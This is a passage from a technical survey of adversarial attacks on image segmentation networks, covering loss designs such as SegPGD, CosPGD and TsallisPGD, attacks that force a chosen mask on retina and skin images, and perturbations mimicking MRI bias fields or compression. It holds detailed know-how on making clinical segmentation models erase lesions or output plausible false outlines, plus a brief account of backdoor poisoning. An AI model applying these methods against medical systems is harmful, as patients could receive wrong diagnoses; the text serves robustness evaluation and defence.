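DAG uses differences between logits instead of cross-entropy, so every active pixel has the same weight, however confident the network is. In the 1,000-pixel example, the 100 correct pixels contribute 100 units and the fooled ones contribute nothing. DAG also has no fixed perturbation budget. Its 200 steps of 0.5 could add up to 100 grey levels, but the change stays below 10 in the example Xie and colleagues show.

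### SegPGD

Gu and colleagues found that ignoring the fooled pixels altogether works poorly. An adversarial perturbation is fragile, and once a pixel drops out of the loss, later steps can turn it back to the correct label. Their attack keeps both groups of pixels and changes the weight between them:

L = (1 − λ)/N · Σ over correct pixels of Lᵢ + λ/N · Σ over wrong pixels of Lᵢ

λ(t) = (t − 1) / 2T

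Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. At each step SegPGD runs the network, sorts the pixels into correct and wrong, computes the weighted loss, and then moves and clips the image exactly as PGD does. At the first step λ is 0, so only correct pixels contribute to the loss. By the last step λ is almost ½, which gives both groups nearly equal weight and makes the attack almost identical to PGD. This linear schedule did about as well as two curved ones and better than fixed values of λ.

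SegPGD's weighting is weaker than it looks. It helps most at the start of an attack, when few pixels are fooled, and much less later, when many are. In the 1,000-pixel example, the two groups contribute about equally when λ is about 0.01, with 9.9 units from the correct pixels and 8.9 from the fooled ones. A 100-step attack reaches that value at its third step. At step 51, λ is 0.25, and the fooled pixels contribute 223 units while the correct ones contribute 7.5.

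### CosPGD

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, object that SegPGD sorts pixels with a hard switch. A tiny change in probability can move a pixel from one group to the other, and its weight jumps. CosPGD replaces the switch with a continuous weight, the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer:

L = Σᵢ cos(softmax(fᵢ), eᵢ) · Lᵢ

The vector eᵢ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so the cosine is pᵢ divided by the length of the probability vector. With two classes, it is 0.994 at pᵢ = 0.9 and 0.010 at pᵢ = 0.01. The correctly classified pixels in the example now contribute 9.9 units and the misclassified ones 9.0. CosPGD has no schedule to tune. For a targeted attack, it uses 1 minus the cosine, so pixels whose predictions are far from their target class get the most weight.

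These figures apply when the cosine is a fixed multiplier within each step. If a program differentiates the cosine as well, the product no longer rises steadily as p falls. With two classes it peaks near p = 0.4, so the attack would pull a pixel at p = 0.01 back towards the decision boundary, leaving it wrong by only a small margin.

Agnihotri and colleagues found that the gradient changed more and more from one step to the next during a SegPGD attack, while under CosPGD the changes stayed stable and the gradient reversed direction less often. This matters when an evaluation uses few steps. After three steps of SegPGD, the network PSPNet appeared more robust than DeepLabV3, but from five steps on it appeared less robust. Under CosPGD, DeepLabV3 appeared more robust from the beginning.

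### Several losses instead of one

Croce and colleagues designed three further losses and found that none of them was the best everywhere. The Jensen–Shannon loss measures the distance between the predicted probabilities p and the correct answer e through their average m = (p + e)/2:

L = ½ D(p ‖ m) + ½ D(e ‖ m)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This loss cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, and its gradient shrinks to zero as the true-class probability p approaches zero. This is useful in an attack on segmentation because the attack can move on to other pixels once it has fooled some. It would be a defect in training a classifier, since training could hardly correct an image that the network gets confidently wrong. However, the fooled pixels stop dominating the gradient only when p is very small. At p = 0.01, the 900 fooled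 pixels still contribute 20.6 units to the gradient, compared with 3.4 from the pixels not yet fooled, and the two groups balance only at about p = 0.001.

Masked cross-entropy counts a pixel's loss only while its label is correct, as DAG does. Croce and colleagues acknowledge the same danger that Gu and colleagues described, namely that pixels can flip back and forth. Their third loss, balanced masked cross-entropy, also divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels N꜀ of its class c in the training images. It lowers mean IoU, the average of the IoU over all classes, by way of an upper bound. With TP, FP and FN for a class's true positive, false positive and false negative pixels,

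IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN)

The right-hand side is the share of the class's pixels that the network labels correctly. An attack can lower this share one image at a time, whereas the mean IoU on these benchmarks depends on all test images together.

The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs an attack with each of the three losses for 300 steps and keeps the worst result. For pixel accuracy, it picks the most damaging attack for each image. For mean IoU, it starts with the single attack that works best across all images, then goes through the images in random order and switches to another attack wherever that lowers the overall score. The search usually settles after 5 to 10 rounds. Medical studies that compute Dice separately for each scan do not need this search, because they can take the lowest score for each scan.

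SEA also changes the optimizer to APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size when progress stalls, and starts with a perturbation budget above the final limit. With 300 steps and a final limit of 8/255, it runs 90 steps at 16/255, 90 at 12/255 and 120 at 8/255. Each stage starts from the previous result, projected onto the smaller range. With the same total number of steps, this schedule did better in almost every case than attacking at 8/255 throughout or restarting from random points.

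Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, put the choice of pixels into a single parameter, q:

L = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

This multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by p^(1−q). As q approaches 1, the factor approaches 1 and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For smaller q, the attack concentrates on pixels whose true-class probability is near (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 0.75 for q = −2 and 0.5 for q = 0. TsallisPGD raises q from −2 to 1 during the attack, so it starts with pixels that the network labels correctly and confidently, then shifts to pixels with lower true-class probability.

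The table gives each loss's logit gradient in the 1,000-pixel example. Only the shares matter, because DAG rescales the gradient at every step and the other attacks use only its signs.

| Attack loss | 900 fooled pixels | 100 correct pixels | Share of correct pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 891 | 10 | 1% |
| DAG | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| SegPGD, step 1 of 100 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| SegPGD, step 51 of 100 | 223 | 7.5 | 3% |
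| CosPGD, two classes | 9.0 | 9.9 | 52% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 20.6 | 3.4 | 14% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| TsallisPGD, q = −2 | 0.001 | 7.3 | over 99% |
| TsallisPGD, q = 0 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 50% |

A high share is not always better, since an attack that ignores its fooled pixels may lose them again.

### Attacking Dice directly

Medical researchers often train networks on a smooth version of the Dice score, and an attacker can lower the same quantity. Let pᵢ now be the predicted probability of foreground, and let yᵢ be 1 for pixels inside the expert's outline and 0 outside:

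D = 2I / S, with I = Σ pᵢyᵢ and S = Σ pᵢ + Σ yᵢ

The derivative of Dice with respect to pᵢ is 2(S − I)/S² for a foreground pixel and −2I/S² for a background pixel. Multiplying by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) gives the derivative with respect to the logit. This factor is 0.0099 at pᵢ = 0.01 and 0.09 at pᵢ = 0.9. If all 1,000 pixels in the earlier example belong to the foreground, the fooled and correct pixels contribute in the ratio 8.9 to 9.0, the same as for TsallisPGD with q = 0. Dice therefore gives each fooled pixel less weight than a correct one without any added weighting.

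An attack on Dice differs more in how it treats the background. In the earlier example of a 2 × 2 lesion in a 10 × 10 image, an attack that erases the lesion and changes nothing else gives a pixel accuracy of 96% and a Dice of 0. An attack that turns all 96 background pixels into lesion and leaves the lesion alone gives a pixel accuracy of 4% and a Dice of 2 × 4 / (100 + 4) = 0.08. The second attack is far stronger by pixel accuracy but slightly weaker by Dice. An attack on Dice also puts less weight on the background as it succeeds, because the background derivative contains the overlap I, which goes to zero as the lesion disappears.

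Balanced cross-entropy lies in between. Its upper bound is the average of the share of lesion pixels labeled correctly and the share of background pixels labeled correctly, so it falls from 1 to 0.5 whether an attack makes the model label every pixel as background or every pixel as lesion.

The main studies on photographs do not attack Dice. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) introduces a similar attack, designed to lower the cosine similarity between the whole label map and all of the network's logits. For two binary masks, cosine similarity is the shared area divided by the geometric mean of the two areas, while Dice divides it by the arithmetic mean. None of the other nine attacks in the paper's set made this one redundant.

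### Results on photographs

Researchers developed these methods on Pascal VOC, a set of internet photographs with 20 object classes and a background class, and on Cityscapes, which shows streets filmed from a car. They later added ADE20K, a harder set of varied scenes. On 736 VOC images, DAG lowered an early segmentation network's mean IoU from 65.5% to 4.1%. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the same perturbations before adding them, the mean IoU stayed at 65.5%, so the damage came from the perturbations' pattern rather than their size.

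*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) was the first broad comparison of networks. It tested eight architectures on VOC and Cityscapes with FGSM and its iterative versions, using perturbation limits from 0.25 to 32 grey levels, and reported what share of its clean IoU each network kept. Even at a limit of 0.25, where the perturbation usually disappears when software rounds the image to whole grey levels, every network lost at least 9% of its clean IoU.

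The networks varied widely in robustness, and size did not explain the differences. Networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, held up better than plain ones, and a 1.5 MB model was often about as robust as a 513 MB one. The most robust was a version of DeepLab v2 that processes each image at three resolutions. Under the strongest attack, with a limit of 8 grey levels, it kept 21.5% of its clean IoU, compared with 15.5% for the version that uses only full resolution. Perturbations also transferred poorly between resolutions. One computed at half resolution reduced the half-resolution network to 18% of its IoU but did no measurable harm at full resolution.

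Arnab and colleagues also warned against relying on JPEG compression or a random amount of blur as a defence. These transformations made the attack much weaker, but most of the benefit vanished when the attack averaged its gradient over ten random versions of the transformation. Their recommendation to prefer certain architectures in safety-critical uses for their "inherent robustness" is less convincing now. At 8 grey levels, their iterative attack took only 10 steps with plain cross-entropy. Matyasko and colleagues blame such early studies for the mistaken belief that segmentation networks are inherently more robust than classifiers.

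The same thing happened with defended models. DDC-AT, an adversarial training method by Xu and colleagues, seemed to make networks robust with little loss of accuracy on clean images. The table shows how its PSPNet model performed on VOC under attack, with perturbations limited to 8/255.

| Attack | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| None | about 76% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 28.5% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.5% |
| CosPGD, 300 steps | 3.2% |
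| SegPGD, 300 steps | 1.3% |
| SEA | 0.0% |

Gu and colleagues measured the two PGD results, and Croce and colleagues measured the other three. A network trained on three-step PGD did no better on Cityscapes, where its mean IoU fell from 28.8% under 10 attack steps to 4.0% under 100. Halmosi and colleagues retrained SegPGD's adversarially trained networks from the published code, because the original models were not available, and ran ten attacks on each image. Pixel accuracy fell to nearly zero for networks trained on batches of half clean and half adversarial images, as in both DDC-AT and SegPGD.

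Croce and colleagues started adversarial training from a classifier that was already robust, and their VOC model still had 71.7% pixel accuracy and 34.6% mean IoU under SEA at 8/255. Halmosi and colleagues confirmed that such models still classify many pixels correctly under attack, but found that they tend to lose small objects while preserving large ones. The usual mean IoU hides this because it pools all images, so Halmosi and colleagues recommend also computing it for each image.

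The ranking of the attacks is less settled than each paper suggests. Agnihotri and colleagues report that PGD lowered DeepLabV3 on VOC to 6.8% mean IoU, SegPGD to 2.7% and CosPGD to almost 0%. Gu and colleagues had lowered the same architecture to 2.9% with 100 steps of PGD alone, so the baselines are not equivalent. In the comparison by Croce and colleagues, SegPGD lowered pixel accuracy more than CosPGD in all 18 settings. Matyasko and colleagues then tested every loss with the same APGD optimizer and the same shrinking budget, and CosPGD was stronger than SegPGD on average.

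The optimizer probably explains much of this reversal. Under CosPGD at 12/255, the robust VOC model of Croce and colleagues kept 56.6% pixel accuracy in their own test and 34.6% in the later one. Both papers report 31.5% with masked cross-entropy, which Croce and colleagues had already paired with the better optimizer. Changing the optimizer thus lowered accuracy under CosPGD by 22 points, while the better losses differ by only a few points.

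TsallisPGD ranked first on average over the 21 settings that Matyasko and colleagues tested. Its lead over masked cross-entropy is often small (30.7% against 31.5% in the case above). On a defended Cityscapes model at 1/255, it did worse than masked cross-entropy (4.1% against 2.7%). SEA, which uses three times as many steps, brought the robust VOC model down to 28.1%. A careful evaluation therefore needs several attacks.

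*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark that ran PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD on a range of segmentation models, found strong correlations between the models' scores under different attacks, with some exceptions. A weak attack can thus rank models roughly correctly and still make all of them look too robust. In *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) searched for the smallest perturbation that fools a network and found that earlier methods had overestimated its size, which also makes networks look too robust. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) choose sensitive pixels first and then spread the attack to more confident ones, roughly the reverse of TsallisPGD's order. They too report a stronger attack than existing methods, but Matyasko and colleagues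 did not include it in their comparison.

### Small organs, two classes and absurd masks

Malik and colleagues have since run PGD and CosPGD on medical scans, but some of these attacks' objectives suit medical images poorly. A pancreas or a lesion may fill 1% of an image. In an unweighted sum over pixels, the other 99% of the terms then come from the background, and high pixel accuracy under attack may only mean that the model still labels the background correctly. Halmosi and colleagues report an example from VOC, in which a PSPNet trained only on SegPGD images had 46% pixel accuracy under attack, but only 9% when they excluded background pixels. Without an attack, its accuracy on the non-background pixels was only 38%, compared with 88% for a normally trained network.

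Their finding that small objects are often easier to attack is another reason to report Dice for each structure separately. But the finding comes from photographs, where small objects differ from large ones in more than size, so it needs to be tested on lesions.

Many medical masks have only two classes, so a fooled pixel can take only one other label, and an attack that makes every pixel wrong returns the exact inverse of the expert's mask. DAG's random permutation can likewise only swap the two classes. In the 10 × 10 image, the network would mark 96 pixels as lesion and leave a 2 × 2 hole where the lesion is. Pixel accuracy and Dice would both be 0, the best possible score for the attacker, but anyone who looked at the mask would see the error and could recover the correct outline from it.

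These benchmarks rank an attack higher the more of the mask it destroys. The outline drawn 1 mm too far in, which removed 27% of a 10 mm lesion's volume, would rank near the bottom because its Dice score is still 0.84. An attack that scattered a liver mask across the spine and lungs would rank near the top, even though a clinician would reject the mask at a glance. Such a mask could do harm only where software passes on a measurement without showing the mask, and even there a simple check on volume or position could catch it. Erasing a small lesion is an exception, because the resulting empty mask looks like that of a healthy patient. To produce other errors that a clinician might accept, an attacker has to choose the false outline in advance, as Ozbulak and colleagues did with their Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack.

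## Attacks that force a chosen mask

A false mask with a normal size, a smooth border and a single connected shape is more dangerous than one scattered across the image, because nobody has a reason to question it. It also passes simple automatic checks on volume or position, so the software uses it to compute a dose or a cup-to-disc ratio.

Ozbulak and colleagues criticized Dense Adversary Generation because the attacker does not choose the shape of the output, and in a medical image the odd result reveals that the input was tampered with. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) had already described a careful attacker's goal as an inconspicuous attack, one that does not make a person monitoring the system suspicious, at least at a cursory look. The input may change only slightly, and the mask must look mostly as a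 person would expect for that scene.

An outline can have the normal shape of an optic disc but lie beside the pale disc in the photograph. This would deceive a doctor who sees only the outline, or only a number computed from it, but probably not one who sees the outline drawn over the image. To deceive both doctors, the attacker needs a false border that looks plausible on the image. In the earlier glaucoma example, making the disc 0.3 mm taller was enough to make a diseased eye look healthier.

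### The Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack

The Adaptive Segmentation Mask Attack (ASMA) looks for the smallest perturbation P that makes the network return a target mask T:

minimize ‖P‖₂ so that mask(X + P) = T, with all values of X + P between 0 and 1

It moves towards this goal in small steps:

Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ + αₙPₙ

Ozbulak and colleagues developed the direction Pₙ and the step size αₙ in three stages. They began with a static mask, in which every pixel contributes to every step:

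Pₙ = Σᵢ ∇ₓ g(i, tᵢ)

Here g(i, c) is the network's output for class c at pixel i, and tᵢ is the class that the target mask assigns to that pixel. Each step raises the foreground output inside the target outline and the background output outside it. Most pixels usually have the desired label already, since much of the image is background in both masks. Their contribution to the gradient can still outweigh that of the pixels that need to change.

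The adaptive mask removes them. If yᵢ is the label that the network currently gives pixel i, then

Pₙ = Σ ∇ₓ g(i, tᵢ), summed only over pixels with yᵢ ≠ tᵢ

As more pixels reach their target, fewer contribute, and the gradient tends to shrink. A small fixed step size then brings the attack to a halt, while a large one makes the perturbation bigger than necessary. The third stage therefore increases the step size as the current mask Yₙ approaches the target:

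αₙ = β · IoU(T, Yₙ) + τ

Ozbulak and colleagues set τ to 10⁻⁷ and tried values of β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. With the largest β, the step size at perfect overlap is 101 times the step size at no overlap.

ASMA adds the gradient itself, whereas PGD adds only its sign, so the pixels with the most influence change much more than the rest. Unlike PGD, ASMA also sets no limit on how much each pixel can change. Its stated goal is a small ‖P‖₂, but no term in the update penalizes a large one, so the perturbation stays small only if the attack takes few, small steps.

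### Moving a disc by one pixel

The attack is easy to trace on a row of four pixels with intensities 0.96, 0.88, 0.28 and 0.36. The two bright pixels on the left represent an optic disc. A tiny network gives each pixel the score

sᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ + 2xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ − 2

where positions outside the row count as 0. The network's output is sᵢ for "disc" and −sᵢ for "background", so it labels a pixel as disc when the score is positive. The scores are 0.80, 1.00, −0.20 and −1.00, and the mask covers pixels 1 and 2.

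The attacker wants the disc one pixel further right, on pixels 2 and 3. Pixels 2 and 4 already have the desired labels, so only pixels 1 and 3 contribute to the first step. The gradient for lowering pixel 1's score is (−2, −1, 0, 0) and the gradient for raising pixel 3's score is (0, 1, 2, 1), so their sum is (−2, 0, 2, 1). With β = 0.06 and τ = 0.03, the step size is 0.05 at an IoU of 1/3 and 0.07 at an IoU of 2/3.

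| Step | Contributing pixels | Step size | Scores after the step | IoU with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.80, 1.00, −0.20, −1.00 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 0.05 | 0.60, 1.00, 0.05, −0.80 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.25, 0.72, −0.02, −0.80 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 0.05 | 0.05, 0.72, 0.23, −0.60 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.07 | −0.30, 0.44, 0.16, −0.60 | 1 |

Pixel 3 reaches its target at step 1 and drops out of the sum. Step 2 then darkens pixel 2 to change pixel 1, which pulls the score of pixel 3 just below zero again. Gu and colleagues observed this flipping back and forth in attacks that ignore fooled pixels. Here it adds two steps, because pixel 3 re-enters the sum as soon as its label is wrong.

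With the static mask, all four pixels contribute and the direction is (−1, 2, 2, −1). Darkening pixel 1 and brightening pixel 2 have equal and opposite effects on pixel 1's score, so it stays at 0.80. The score begins to fall only at the second step, when pixel 2 is fully white and can't get brighter. At a fixed step size of 0.05, the static version needs ten steps to reach the target, and its perturbation has an ℓ₂ norm of 0.96, compared with 0.55 for the adaptive version.

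### Results on optic discs and skin lesions

Ozbulak and colleagues trained two U-Nets, one on photographs of the retina and one on photographs of skin lesions from a public challenge. For each attack, they picked the target at random from the masks of other images in the same dataset. The averages in the table come from 1,000 adversarial examples. For each version of the attack, they tried three or four step-size settings and reported the one with the highest average IoU. The largest change is the ℓ∞ norm, on an intensity scale from 0 to 1.

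| Version | Disc IoU | Disc ℓ₂ | Disc largest change | Lesion IoU | Lesion ℓ₂ | Lesion largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static mask | 47% | 4.60 | 0.22 | 43% | 11.76 | 0.24 |
| Adaptive mask | 94% | 2.82 | 0.17 | 89% | 4.11 | 0.16 |
| Adaptive mask and growing step (ASMA) | 97% | 2.47 | 0.17 | 89% | 3.88 | 0.16 |

The adaptive mask produces nearly all of the improvement, 47 of the 50 points on optic discs and all 46 on skin lesions. The growing step size mainly makes the attack on discs more consistent, reducing the standard deviation of the IoU from 7 to 2 points. On lesions it leaves the average IoU unchanged and makes the perturbation about 6% smaller.

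The 47% for the static mask is hard to interpret because Ozbulak and colleagues do not report how much the network's original masks overlapped with the targets. In the four-pixel example, the IoU was 1/3 before the attack. If the photographs show the disc in roughly the same place, two patients' masks will also overlap, and some of the 47% may have been present before the static attack. This doesn't cast doubt on the 97%, since two patients' discs would rarely match so closely by chance.

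### How visible the changes are

Ozbulak and colleagues describe the modifications as "for the most part, invisible to the bare eye". They support this with example images and with the ℓ₂ norm, noting that a value of 3.88 corresponds to changing less than 1% of the image. The claim is much harder to support with the largest change to a single pixel, which averages 0.17 on optic discs and 0.16 on skin lesions, or 43 and 41 grey levels out of 255. Both are more than five times the limit of 8/255 that Malik and colleagues used for medical scans.

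Both measurements can be correct because they describe different properties. The paper does not give the image size, but a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, which has 196,608 values, fits the figure of less than 1%. At that size, an ℓ₂ norm of 3.88 means a root-mean-square change of 0.009, or about two grey levels. An attack that changed every value by 8/255 would have an ℓ₂ norm of 13.9. ASMA therefore changes the image less in total and concentrates more of the change in a few places. At most about 590 values could change by 0.16 without the ℓ₂ norm exceeding 3.88.

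Whether anyone would notice a few hundred strongly altered values depends on where they are. They might look like noise in the hair and texture around a skin lesion, but could appear as specks on the smooth surface of an optic disc. Ozbulak and colleagues did not ask observers to tell altered images from originals.

A targeted attack can work with smaller changes. In *Adversarial Heart Attack*, Bortsova, Dubost and colleagues (2021) forced chosen outlines on chest X-rays while changing each pixel by at most 2% of the intensity range. ASMA might also work with a per-pixel limit, but its published figures can't be compared directly with results obtained under a limit of 8/255.

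### Earlier attacks with a chosen output

Ozbulak and colleagues wrongly describe Dense Adversary Generation as the only method proposed before theirs for generating adversarial examples against segmentation, and their own as the first targeted attack with a convincing shape of the attacker's choice. At least three papers from 2017 had already described attacks that force segmentation networks to return chosen masks. Xie and colleagues mention two of them as concurrent work in the paper that Ozbulak and colleagues cite. Medical researchers also knew of these two, since *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning*, a medical imaging paper from 2019, lists both alongside Dense Adversary Generation as the state of the art.

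In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) removed people from the predicted masks of street scenes. To build the target mask, they took the network's prediction and gave each "person" pixel the class of the nearest non-person pixel, such as road or pavement, leaving all other labels unchanged. They then used an iterative sign-gradient attack, as in PGD, to push the network's prediction towards this mask. With changes of about 10 grey levels, the attack hid over 85% of the person pixels and preserved over 97% of the rest.

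The same procedure would erase a lesion from a medical mask. In a two-class task, the attacker can simply fill the gap with background, the only other class. The attacker needs only the network's prediction, not an expert's outline or another patient's mask.

Metzen and colleagues computed a single perturbation that works on many images. In one experiment, they trained it on 2,975 photographs to make the network always return the mask of one chosen street scene. On new photographs, 91% of pixels received the chosen label when changes to each pixel were limited to 10 grey levels. In another experiment, a single perturbation hid 92% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 86% of the background. Perturbations computed separately for each image achieved both aims almost perfectly.

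Metzen and colleagues also anticipated the adaptive mask. They noticed that the gradients of different pixels can point in opposite directions, and that making the network more confident about pixels it already assigns to their target class can prevent other pixels from changing. They therefore set a pixel's loss to zero once the network gave its target class a probability above 0.75. ASMA drops a pixel as soon as the network assigns it the target class, however narrowly. In the four-pixel example, pixel 3 dropped out with a score of 0.05, a probability of 0.52. The threshold of 0.75 would have kept it in the sum and made it less likely to flip back.

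Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, had even borrowed their target masks in the same way. They took the correct mask of one street photograph and forced the network to return it for another. They also forced an output that no street scene could produce, the outline of a minion, a cartoon character. Their contribution was a loss that includes the evaluation metric itself:

L = Pr(γ > g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ)) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

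Here ŷ is the predicted mask, y is the correct mask or, in a targeted attack, the mask the attacker wants, and g(x, y) is the network's score for a whole mask. The function ℓ measures the error between the two masks, for example with IoU, and γ is a standard normal random variable. IoU has no useful gradient because labels change in jumps, but the probability changes smoothly with the scores. An untargeted attack raises L, and a targeted attack lowers it.

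Cisse and colleagues compared the perturbations produced by Houdini and cross-entropy. At the halfway point by IoU, Houdini's were 30% smaller in the untargeted attack and 27% smaller in the targeted one. When the targeted attacks ran to the end, the two losses produced perturbations of almost the same size. The paper shows examples of the borrowed masks but does not report the average overlap with the target.

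The contribution of Ozbulak and colleagues is therefore narrower than they claim. They brought targeted attacks to two-class medical images, measured the overlap with the target mask over 1,000 examples and showed how much each part of the method adds. They also present their study as the first of its kind in medical imaging. Paschali and colleagues had attacked brain MRI segmentation a year earlier, though that attack did not aim for a chosen mask.

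### Later targeted attacks

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Target attack on biomedical image segmentation model based on multi-scale gradients*, attacked U-Nets on the same two datasets. ASMA computes its gradient only from the network's final output, while their Multi-scale Attack also disturbs the network's internal features and uses gradients from several scales and a cross-entropy loss. A U-Net's coarse layers process context and its fine layers process edges, so using several scales plausibly helps the attack move a whole region and its border at once.

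Shao and colleagues report that their attack achieves a high IoU with the target mask, and smaller ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ distances from the original image than the best existing method. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023), a review of attacks on eye images, identifies that method as ASMA. The smaller ℓ∞ distance is the more useful improvement, because ASMA's main weakness was that it made large changes to single pixels. But the Shao and ASMA studies use the same architecture and the same two datasets, so they provide little evidence about CT, MRI or other networks.

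*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) describes backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training so that a chosen pattern in an image, the trigger, later causes an error. One of its targets is the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that outlines whatever object a user points to. The attacks distort a mask, erase it or invent one where there is no object, which in a hospital would correspond to a wrong outline, a missed lesion or a false lesion. Erasure was the least reliable of the three and still succeeded in 91% of cases. The attacker needs access to the training process, whereas ASMA works on a finished model that nobody has tampered with.

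### Whether a clinician would accept the mask

Ozbulak and colleagues call their masks realistic, but they report no test in which clinicians saw the forced mask on top of the image. A mask taken from a random patient may be twice the size of the lesion in the photograph and cover healthy skin, which a dermatologist would notice immediately. After the universal attack by Metzen and colleagues had removed the pedestrians, the rest of the mask looked patchy, and they expected a person to become suspicious on closer inspection. About 14% of the background pixels had lost their original label.

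The most dangerous targets are probably small changes to the correct outline, and tests with random targets do not measure how precisely an attack can produce them. If an attacker wants to shrink a circular lesion from a radius of 10 mm to 9 mm, the true and false masks have an IoU of 0.81. An attack that reaches its target with an IoU of 0.89, the average on skin lesions, leaves an error more than half as large as the intended change. The final outline could be smaller than planned, or hardly different from the correct one. Small changes may well be easier to force, since nearly all pixels start on target, but this needs a separate experiment, which should also measure the diameter or cup-to-disc ratio that the attacker wants to change.

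An attacker without access to the network's gradients can compute a perturbation on a different network, but it may not produce the chosen mask on the target. Ozbulak and colleagues write that their adversarial examples also worked on other models, but they give no figures. Metzen and colleagues computed a universal perturbation on one network and applied it to another, PSPNet. The IoU between PSPNet's output and the correct masks fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the IoU with the attacker's chosen mask reached only 9.5%. The result was the kind of broken mask that a clinician would reject.

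## Perturbations that resemble imaging artefacts

PGD, DAG and ASMA can change each pixel independently of its neighbours, which produces noise that no scanner would make. Real artefacts have more structure. Brightness drifts slowly across an MRI scan, speckle covers an ultrasound image, and lossy compression discards fine detail block by block. An attacker who imitates one of these effects has fewer ways to alter the image, but much larger changes may go unnoticed because radiologists expect such flaws. The per-pixel limit ε is a poor measure of the size of these changes, and each attack has its own kind of limit, so their results are hard to compare.

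### Uneven brightness in MRI

The magnetic field in an MRI scanner is never perfectly even, so the same tissue can look brighter on one side of an image than on the other. This artefact is the bias field. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation*, multiplied heart scans by an artificial one:

I′ = I × Φ(c), with |Φ − 1| ≤ α at every pixel

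Here c is a 4 × 4 grid of control points, and smooth interpolation fills in the values between them. With the paper's setting of α = 0.3, the attack changes each pixel's brightness by at most 30%. It adjusts only 16 numbers on a 128 × 128 image, whereas PGD would adjust 16,384, one for each pixel.

The search starts from random control points and moves them along a gradient, as PGD does with pixels. It then rescales the field to keep it within the limit α. The search increases the difference between the network's predictions before and after the change, with extra weight on the edges of the two masks. The attacker therefore doesn't need an expert's mask.

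The field can change a pixel at 0.60 to anywhere between 0.42 and 0.78, a shift of up to 46 grey levels and almost six times the usual limit of 8/255. But neighbouring pixels change by nearly the same factor. If heart muscle at 0.40 borders on blood at 0.60 and the field multiplies both by 1.2, they become 0.48 and 0.72. A person would draw the same line because the border is still clear, but a network that relies on absolute brightness may draw a different one. Chen and colleagues found that the attack concentrated on images with an unclear border or a similar structure nearby.

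Chen and colleagues designed their adversarial bias field to improve training, and their tables give the accuracy of the trained networks instead of the drop in Dice score under attack. They also used a single gradient step, so a determined attacker could probably do more damage. But N4, a standard program for removing bias fields, models them in much the same way, so running it after the attack might undo much of the effect. Chen and colleagues ran N4 on their scans before adding the adversarial field, and they don't report a test of running it afterwards.

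Keeping the bias field smooth also weakens the attack, because a high success rate depends on adjusting single pixels. In *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition* (2020), a field that could vary freely from pixel to pixel fooled an X-ray classifier, but it looked like noise rather than a real bias field.

### Adversarial compression of CT volumes

Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation*, attack a scan by compressing it badly on purpose. Their Volumetric Adversarial Frequency Attack (VAFA) works as follows:

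1. Cut the scan into cubes, for example 8 voxels wide, and give each cube a quantization table with one entry per voxel. All entries start at 1.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites each cube as a sum of cosine waves with one coefficient per wave.
3. Divide each coefficient by its table entry, round to a whole number and multiply by the entry again.
4. Turn the coefficients back into voxels, reassemble the scan and run the network on it.
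5. Raise or lower each table entry by 1, depending on the sign of the gradient, and keep it between 1 and q_max.
6. Repeat from step 2, usually for 20 steps in total.

Like JPEG compression, VAFA divides and rounds DCT coefficients. JPEG uses a fixed table that discards what people hardly notice, whereas VAFA learns a separate table for each cube of the scan to raise the Dice loss. A second term penalizes low structural similarity (SSIM) between the original and altered scans. Because rounding has no useful gradient, the attack uses a smooth approximation of it.

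Suppose an organ's edge runs between two pixels with values 130 and 118. Their DCT has two coefficients, the sum divided by √2 (175.4) and the difference divided by √2 (8.5). The first coefficient's quantization table entry stays at 1, so the coefficient rounds to 175.

| Table entry for the difference | Rounded coefficient | Pixels afterwards | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 129.4 and 118.1 | almost unchanged |
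| 16 | 16 | 135.1 and 112.4 | nearly twice as strong |
| 20 | 0 | 123.7 and 123.7 | gone |

The attack can thus erase an edge or exaggerate it by choosing between two similar table entries.

Rounding changes each DCT coefficient by at most half its table entry, so capping the entries at q_max = 20 limits each change to 10. If the DCT preserves lengths, as the usual version does, the root-mean-square change is then at most 10 grey levels, but a single voxel can change by more. This isn't equivalent to the limits of 4 and 8 grey levels that Hanif and colleagues set for PGD, so they also compare the attacks by a perceptual similarity score computed from a network's internal features.

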